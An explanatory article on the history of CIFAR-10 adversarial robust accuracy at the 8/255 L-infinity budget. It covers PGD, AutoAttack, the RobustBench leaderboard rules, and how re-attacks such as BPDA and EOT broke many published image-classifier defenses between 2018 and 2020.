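# CIFAR-10 robust accuracy at the 8/255 L-infinity budget, 2017 to 2025

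## What does robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 measure?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that an image classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change its answer by altering the images within a fixed budget. The best-known version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. A classifier trained without a defense labels 94.78% of the unmodified test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones, according to RobustBench, the public leaderboard that has ranked CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy since 2020. On the same leaderboard, a model from 2017 scores 44.04%, and the leader in April 2026, a model from 2024, scores 73.71%. The meaning of these scores depends on the images, the budget and, above all, the attacks used to test the models.

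### The images and the budget

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, frogs, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each test image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives an image as 3,072 numbers.

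The attacks go back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and named the altered images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called the changes small but "intentionally worst-case". Unlike random noise, the change is chosen because it produces the wrong answer. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, the second of which the network gets wrong.

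A score needs a precise meaning for "small". Write an image as a vector $x$ of $d = 3072$ numbers between 0 and 1, its correct label as $y$, and the classifier as a function $f$ that gives each class a score and answers with the highest. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, and the attacker may use every $\delta$ in the set

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon,\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d\}, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

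The images $x + \delta$ form the L-infinity ball around $x$, cut off where a colour would leave its range. Robust accuracy over $n$ test images is then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta(x_i)\right].$$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition in words. An image counts as an error if even one $\delta$ in the set makes the model mislabel it. Since $\delta = 0$ is in the set, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that the model labels correctly.

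Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11, because no value can fall below zero. The attacker can change every value of every pixel at once. Even if the changes are limited to whole numbers, each of the image's 3,072 values has up to 17 options, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ altered versions of one image.

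The budget comes with two assumptions. The attacker knows the model completely, which researchers call the white-box setting, and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, so that the original label stays correct. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to perturbations of this kind as necessary but not sufficient, and a demonstration in their software guide shows how narrow it is. On 1,000 test images covered in heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the undefended model and 31.1% for a defended one whose robust accuracy is 59.53%. (Across all the kinds of corruption in that fog dataset, defended models do better on average.)

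### Searching the ball

An attacker who cannot try every $\delta$ has to search, and the label itself is a poor guide, since it either flips or does not and gives no hint along the way. Attacks therefore climb the model's loss $L$, a smooth measure of how badly the model does on the correct label. The standard method is PGD, projected gradient descent. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the update

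$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\alpha$ for the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so each colour value moves by a full step up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted one. For an L-infinity ball this is just clipping, one number at a time:

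$$\Pi(z)_j = \min\!\left(\max(z_j,\; x_j - \varepsilon,\; 0),\; x_j + \varepsilon,\; 1\right).$$

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the red value of 120 starts at 123 and its gradient stays positive. It moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. The researchers used 7 steps to produce images for adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked versions of its training images, and 20 steps for their hardest test.

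Madry et al. (2017) also argued that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist that gradient methods rarely find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

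### Why a score can fall but not rise

A success and a failure of PGD carry very different weight. If it finds a $\delta$ that changes the label, the case is closed for that image, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and watch it answer wrongly. If it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been too weak. Write $\mathrm{RA}_A(f)$ for the share of images that the model labels correctly and on which attack $A$ fails. Then

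$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \le \mathrm{RA}_A(f)$$

for every attack $A$, and every published score is an upper bound on the true one.

In an example from the guide by Croce and colleagues, the model with the 59.53% score had a clean accuracy of 92.0% on 50 test images. Its accuracy fell to 58.0% under a simple PGD attack and to 52.0% under two stronger attacks, which found adversarial examples for three more of the images. A weaker attack can't raise the score later, because the earlier adversarial examples still exist. The record can therefore rise only when somebody trains a new model, but a stronger attack on the current one can lower it at any time.

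Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, and exact methods do not scale to large models. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation in the ball can change the label. RobustBench lists one model from 2020 with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, a gap of 40 images out of 10,000. The tradeoff was a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. For models not trained for certification, the certified figure is often far below the true robust accuracy, and RobustBench ranks models only by their accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

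An upper bound is useful if it is tight, and gradient masking is the main threat to tightness. A model with this defect has gradients that are useless to attacks, such as gradients of zero. The attacks then fail even though adversarial examples exist, so the model looks robust when it isn't.

Ordinary arithmetic can be enough to cause it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Let $z_c$ be the model's raw score for class $c$. The gradient of the loss is

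$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{c \ne y} p_c \nabla_x z_c.$$

When the raw scores are very large, the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, and the whole gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a big constant has this effect without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every gradient entry was zero in a 2019 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced the model's accuracy only to 79.67%. The same attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%.

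### AutoAttack

Both searches are part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defense. It is designed to leave the tester nothing to tune, because a badly chosen step size weakens PGD and makes the model look more robust than it is.

APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It runs for 100 iterations, starting with a step as wide as the ball so that it can search broadly. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point it has found.

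APGD-T runs the same search on a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The numerator is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the score of a chosen wrong class $t$, and the denominator compares the highest score with the third and fourth highest. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so a model can't protect itself by inflating its scores. The attack targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

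FAB-T looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and succeeds if that change is within the 8/255 budget. It uses the gradients of the model's class scores instead of the gradient of a loss, and it works on some models with masked gradients.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to an image and uses the model's scores to keep those that bring it closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries per image. It was the most effective of four attacks on k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defense whose output changes in jumps rather than smoothly. The model's clean accuracy of 79.28% fell to 39.99% under APGD-CE, 32.34% under APGD-T and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB-T did not lower it at all.

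AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose a test set has just five images, and each attack runs separately on all of them:

| Image | Unmodified | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | correct | survives | survives | survives | survives | yes |
| Ship | correct | survives | survives | survives | survives | yes |
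| Cat | correct | survives | fooled | fooled | survives | no |
| Truck | correct | survives | survives | survives | fooled | no |
| Deer | wrong | – | – | – | – | no |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 60% or higher, but robust accuracy is 40% because different attacks succeed on the cat and the truck. The average of the four scores, 65%, is irrelevant because an attacker can use whichever attack works. Combining attacks has a smaller effect on real models. Against the 2017 model, Croce and Hein measured 44.75% for APGD-CE, 44.28% for APGD-T, 44.75% for FAB-T and 53.10% for Square Attack. The four together gave 44.04%, which is 24 fewer correctly classified images than under APGD-T, the strongest single attack.

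AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. In the published *eval log* of a 2023 model, fourth on the leaderboard, the model classified 93.27% of the images correctly before any attack. APGD-CE cut that to 73.90% and APGD-T to 71.08%. FAB-T fooled the model on one more image and Square Attack on none, for a final 71.07%. The run took about 23 and a half hours, and the last two attacks used more than 19 of them. On a model without masked gradients, those two attacks are mostly a precaution.

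Because the test is fixed, a defense can defeat these four attacks without being robust. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a single defense with full knowledge of how it works.

### The leaderboard's rules and columns

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and each one is different, so they are hard to use for ranking a hundred models. Comparisons of ordinary attacks can also be flawed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticizes them for mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets. RobustBench gives every model the same test, AutoAttack, and its maintainers restrict which models may enter to make that test reliable.

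To be listed on the leaderboard, a model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must be deterministic, and must not run an optimization loop while it classifies. Croce and colleagues explain that models without usable gradients can be tested only with gradient-free attacks, which are weaker. Randomness makes gradients noisy and makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the same image may get different answers on different runs. An optimization loop makes gradients very hard or very slow to compute. In their view, uncertified defenses that break these rules often hinder the attacks without becoming much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias research, and they intend to relax them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded kinds of model. Until then the leaderboard covers only one broad family of classifiers, so it would not show whether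 a randomized defense was better.

Each entry also needs a public paper, and the developers must share the model's weights with the maintainers, who run the evaluation. If the developers haven't shared the weights, the maintainers may temporarily accept the model using the developers' AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

Two columns report robust accuracy. The "AutoAttack" column gives the result of the standard test. The "best known" column, which determines the ranking, gives the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other evaluation, including adaptive attacks. The columns agree or differ by a few hundredths of a point for most entries, but a larger gap changes which model ranks first. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an extra operation to an already trained model, has the highest AutoAttack figure, 75.28%. An attack that computes gradients through a smooth stand-in for the added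 operation lowered this to 73.10%, so MeanSparse ranks second to the model it builds on, which has 73.71%. Both MeanSparse figures are upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy, so only the lower one can count towards a record.

Another column flags results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack raises the flag when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. It flagged the k-winners-take-all model. The full AutoAttack had left that model's robust accuracy at 18.50%, and an evaluation that gave Square Attack 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

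The leaderboard also has a column for extra data. A tick normally means that the model learned from real images outside the CIFAR-10 training set, usually 500,000 pictures with machine-assigned labels. Models trained on synthetic images from a generative model that itself learned from CIFAR-10 normally have a cross, and a note under the title gives the number of images. The 73.71% model, for example, has a cross and a note about 300 million synthetic images, so a cross does not mean that a model learned from the 50,000 original images alone. MixedNUTS, an ensemble from 2024, is an exception, because it has a tick although its note mentions only synthetic images.

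RobustBench marks seven entries whose developers rounded the budget of 8/255 (0.03137) down to 0.031, or about 7.9/255. The best known is TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, with a score of 53.08%. A smaller budget makes the test slightly easier, so its score at the full 8/255 could not be higher. Its robust accuracy is about 32 points below its clean accuracy. If accuracy fell evenly as the budget grew, which is a crude assumption, the missing 0.1/255 would lower the score by about 0.4 points. That is small compared with the thirty-point gain between 2017 and 2024, but it is more than the 0.34 points between TRADES and the next model above it at the full 8/255.

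## Where did the record begin, and why does the 2017 model score 44 percent?

The record begins with a network that Mądry and colleagues at MIT trained in 2017 on images attacked with PGD. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced adversarial training in 2014, but they used an attack so weak that the resulting networks failed against attacks of more than one step.

### Training against a single step

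That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes one gradient and takes one step as long as the whole budget:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

If the loss rose in a straight line across the L-infinity ball, no attack could do better. At 8/255 it doesn't, and a network can become safe at the one point that FGSM reaches while staying exposed everywhere else. Mądry and colleagues trained a simple network and one with layers ten times as wide on unmodified images, on FGSM images and on PGD images, then attacked all six networks:

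| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unmodified | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images classify those images more accurately than unmodified ones. This is a warning sign of label leaking, in which a network overfits to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces. Single-step training gave no protection against PGD at this budget, where these networks score 0.0%, slightly worse than the networks with no defense.

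Tests that used only FGSM overstated robustness. One earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 refinement, added attacked images made with other networks to the training data. It helped against attackers who couldn't see the model, but Mądry and colleagues noted that PGD reliably found adversarial examples when the attacker could see it. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) reduced such a model's accuracy to 16.43% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a budget of only 2/255.

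### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. In statistics, optimizing against the worst case goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. It is appealing here because a low maximum loss would amount to a guarantee. When the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$ is below $\log 2$, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the network gives the right label. If the maximum loss over the ball is below $\log 2$, the label is right for every permitted $\delta$.

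In practice, PGD may miss the highest loss in the ball. Training then reduces only a lower bound on the worst loss, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The outer step needs the gradient of a maximum with respect to $\theta$. Danskin's theorem supplies it. If $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation for the current parameters, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

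Under the theorem, one can attack the image, treat the result as an ordinary training image and compute the usual gradient. A small change in $\theta$ also moves the worst perturbation, but at a maximum that movement has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but common network components have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the experiment, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

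### The training loop

The wide network is a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. RobustBench lists the released version as a WRN-34-10, meaning a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. Each training update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, and crop and flip them at random.
2. Move each image to a random point in its L-infinity ball.
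3. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 with the parameters fixed.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters.
5. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

Seven steps of 2 can move a colour value by 14, almost the full width of the ball, which is 16. The attack has no restarts, because each later pass through the data attacks every image again from a new random point. Perturbations must be recomputed throughout training, since one that fools the network now may be harmless after a thousand updates. Each update takes seven gradients for the attack and one for the parameters, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

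### What the network could and could not do

Mądry and colleagues attacked the wide network directly and also with images made to fool other networks:

| Source of the gradients | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 87.3% |
| The network itself | FGSM | 56.1% |
| The network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The network itself | PGD, 30 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 46.8% |
| The network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
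| A second copy, trained the same way | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| A copy trained on unmodified images | FGSM | 85.6% |

An attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest wrong score, lowered accuracy slightly less than one using cross-entropy, even with more steps. Increasing the attack from the 7 steps used in training to 20 lowered the network's accuracy by 4.2 points, so the training attack was not the worst case. Attacks using the network's own gradients lowered accuracy far more than those using gradients from another network. This order is expected if the gradients are informative, but gradient masking can reverse it.

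Mądry and colleagues attributed much of the remaining weakness to limited capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes around data points rather than just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. The evidence was clearest on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Small networks that did well when trained on unmodified digits gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, the wide network beat the simple one by 7.9 points on clean images but only 2.1 points under PGD. The group called the result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

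The networks' training losses suggest that capacity was not the main obstacle. On attacked training images, the average loss was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one. Every mislabelled image has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the wide network can have mislabelled at most about 3% of these images. On test images, its accuracy under the same seven-step attack was 50.0%. Most of the missing accuracy is therefore a failure to generalize, which more training images might repair and a larger network alone might not. The training run could also have been improved, since later, better-tuned runs of the same method score at least five points higher on RobustBench.

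### The public challenge

In July 2017 the group, under the name MadryLab (2017), invited other researchers to break a network of this kind. It published the code and architecture but kept the random seed and weights secret. It also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later verify the file. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images. The strongest attack listed for this stage used PGD on a public network trained the same way, and reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%.

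MadryLab released the weights on 10 December 2017 and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. The decline since then, including later results from papers, runs as follows:

| Date | White-box attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2017 | FGSM | 55.55% |
| 10 December 2017 | FGSM, Carlini–Wagner loss | 54.92% |
| 10 December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 47.76% |
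| 10 December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| 21 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, 10 restarts | 44.71% |
| 24 August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| 2019 | Fast Adaptive Boundary attack | 44.51% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted, combined with PGD | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| March 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | 43.99% |

The first four entries are MadryLab's own. The 47.04% figure became the usual reference, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced TRADES, still used it as the score to beat. The model's weights never changed, so every drop in the table comes from better attacks.

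The first outside entries came from Zheng and colleagues, eight months after the release. They noted that PGD training was by then the only uncertified white-box defense from two major 2018 conferences that follow-up attacks had not broken. Ordinary PGD treats each image separately. Their attack adds a term to each step that depends on the other images under attack, which pushes the whole set away from the original data. It reduced the model's accuracy to 44.71%, but plain PGD with ten restarts came within half a point, so much of the early decline came from trying more starting points.

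In February 2019, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* reported an attack that used no gradients, only the released network's responses to queries, and reduced its accuracy to 47.16%. That is close to the 47.04% under 20-step PGD with full access to the network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score depended on masked gradients.

### Why more restarts were not enough

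By late 2019, extra restarts had almost stopped helping. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) carefully tuned ordinary PGD and ran it with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, but lowered the model's robust accuracy only to 44.51%. They traced the problem to the loss. Suppose the model labels a picture of a cat "frog" at one edge of the ball, while at the other edge "dog" comes close but is never the top label. The usual loss pushes each run towards whichever wrong class is ahead, so a run that starts on the dog's side stops at the dog's edge, with the cat still correctly labelled. If the two sides are equally large, one run succeeds half the time and two runs succeed 75% of the time, but if the frog's side is tiny, even hundreds of runs may miss it.

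Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs separately against each wrong class $t$, maximizing that class's score minus the correct class's score, $z_t - z_y$. A run aimed at "frog" therefore can't switch to "dog" partway through. They proved that if the network is linear within the ball, one run per wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10, always finds the best attack. They also found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear over such short distances. The attack reduced the released network's robust accuracy to 44.05%, or 44.03% with the usual loss as a tenth target.

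*Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) changed the starting points instead. Adversarial training makes a network's scores insensitive to small changes in the input, so random points in the ball produce nearly identical scores, and runs from them tend to end in similar places. The method draws a random weight for each class score, then takes a few steps to increase the weighted sum before the attack begins. On an adversarially trained network, this raised the average distance between the scores at different starting points from 0.376 to 6.406. With 20 restarts of 160 steps each, the attack reduced the released network's accuracy to 43.99%, using about a fiftieth of the computation that MultiTargeted had used.

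Better attacks lowered the network's accuracy from 47.04% under 20-step PGD to 43.99%, a difference of 305 test images, or about one in fifteen of those it had classified correctly under PGD. The conjecture that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD was only slightly too strong. By comparison, a normally trained network loses almost all of its accuracy to PGD alone.

Different attacks also reached almost the same score. Gowal and colleagues pooled MultiTargeted, tuned PGD and their combination, counting an image as lost if any of them succeeded, and the score was still 44.03%. Five months later, Tashiro and colleagues lowered it by four images. This agreement doesn't prove that the true robust accuracy is near 44%.

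Strictly, the baseline is 43.99%, the lowest of these results, although RobustBench still lists AutoAttack's 44.04%, a difference of five images, as the best known figure. For the record, 44.04% is the more useful starting point because the later models were also tested with AutoAttack.

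## Which early records fell when defenses were attacked again between 2018 and 2020?

Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of researchers attacked dozens of published defenses again. Every CIFAR-10 claim above 62.5% that they tested at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255 fell below 37%, including the highest, which was 80%. The 2017 network had a lower original score, but better attacks reduced it by only about three points, to 44.04%.

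### Three ways to lose a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the nine ICLR 2018 defenses whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not proved. They tested each defense under the threat model in its own paper, so a successful attack counted directly against the original claim. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by a defense's design rather than by what the network learns. The attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The researchers identified three kinds of obfuscated gradients and gave a technique for overcoming each.

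A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, though numerical errors can have the same effect. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get its prediction, but replaces the awkward step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Many defenses put a filter $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$ to clean up the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest replacement is then the identity function, which has a slope of 1:

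$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each gradient is slightly off, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. The attack has to use the real filter for the prediction. When the researchers used the smooth function there too, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and failed completely against another.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices while classifying. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which averages over many draws. If $t$ is a random transformation of the image, then

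$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right],$$

so the average of sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the average prediction. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, and its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Averaging ten gradients per step, and repairing a division by numbers close to zero, reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defense randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its developers had dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

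Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run a long loop before they classify. Differentiating through the loop multiplies many slopes together, so the product becomes either close to zero or very large. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterization, which means finding a function $h$ whose outputs the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of over images and no longer has to differentiate through the loop.

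PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby, and its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get around this process and reduced accuracy to 9%. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, a similar method for handwritten digits. Its generator could produce adversarial digits that would defeat a perfect version of the defense, but the real version altered those digits before classifying them. The researchers therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images.

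Only two of the nine defenses did not obfuscate their gradients, and both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% at a budget of 0.015, where the Mądry method keeps more than 70%.

### How thermometer encoding went from 80% to 30%

The 80% claim was made for thermometer encoding, which Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow presented at ICLR 2018. It replaces each colour value $x$ with a string of $l$ digits, in which digit $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

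At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move the value 0.66 anywhere from 0.629 to 0.691, but the code stays the same because that range contains no threshold. A value of 0.59 can reach 0.621, which crosses the threshold at 0.6 and switches on the sixth digit. The encoding therefore blocks only some changes. It also gives PGD no useful gradient, because the gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at them.

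Buckman and colleagues built a replacement attack, LS-PGA, that works on the codes, and used it for both training and testing. The encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack, and adding adversarial training raised that to 80%. But images made to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy to 67%, which pointed to a problem, because an attacker who can't see a model should not do better than one who can.

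Athalye and colleagues replaced the staircase with a set of ramps when computing gradients:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(x - k/l,\, 0\right),\, 1\right).$$

Rounding each ramp up to a whole number recovers the thermometer code. (The paper prints this as rounding down, which would turn every digit into 0.) For a value of 0.59, the ramps have a slope of 1 for the five thresholds below it and 0 for those above it, which gives the attack a direction. The predictions still come from the real encoding.

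With the encoding alone, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and to 1% at half the budget, so the encoding gave no measurable protection. For the adversarially trained version, the researchers first reproduced the 80% with LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA, 17 points below the 47% they reported for plain adversarial training. They attributed the shortfall to training only against LS-PGA, which does not make a network robust to stronger attacks.

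The 67% result is an example of a more general test. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack has failed rather than that a defense has worked:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random guessing inside the ball finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
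- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They added that these signs may not catch every case, and a later defense proved them right.

### Thirteen more defenses

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check how good those tests were, the researchers chose thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas, all from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. They reported the result for every defense they chose, and robust accuracy fell substantially for all thirteen. Because they chose the defenses by hand, the result doesn't show what share of all defenses would fail, but it does show that acceptance at a conference and an adaptive attack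 by the developers were weak evidence of robustness.

Existing techniques were enough to break these defenses, some of which had originally been tested with attacks that stopped too early. One defense trained an ensemble of networks to produce diverse predictions, and its developers had tested it with several attacks of only ten small steps each. At a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255, they reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack on the images still classified correctly brought accuracy to 0%.

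Earlier attacks on other defenses had pursued the wrong goal. Two of the thirteen defenses add random noise to an image and flag it as adversarial if the classifier responds unusually. Standard attacks produce images that are either too sensitive or too insensitive to noise, so the detector catches them. For one of these defenses, *The Odds are Odd*, the researchers altered the target image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This let the altered image pass the detector, and accuracy fell to 17%, then to 0% once the attack also averaged over the noise. A more thorough search with the original loss would not have helped, because maximizing that loss did not produce a successful attack.

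K-winners-take-all deliberately makes a network's output jump by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The researchers smoothed out the jumps by estimating each gradient from 20,000 sampled small changes to the image, then ran PGD for 100 steps. This cut the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defense from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have left the network far more robust.

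ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The original evaluation used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the random deletions. An attack that did both reduced accuracy to 15% at 8/255. The version of ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because its training images were also generated with the weaker attack, as with thermometer encoding.

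Some defenses kept part of their robust accuracy under the new attacks. Mixup inference, which blends each image with random others and averages the predictions, fell from 57% to 43.9% when combined with adversarial training. The underlying network scored 42.5% without it, so mixup inference may have added about one point of real robustness, rather than the roughly fourteen originally reported. For twelve of the thirteen defenses, the developers confirmed the attacks; for the thirteenth, they did not reply.

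### Had evaluations improved?

In February 2020, Carlini, who worked on both studies, wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". Instead, he found that "defenses are failing in just the same way as before", mostly by making gradient descent harder. He was most worried that the papers included long arguments that their defenses did not do this.

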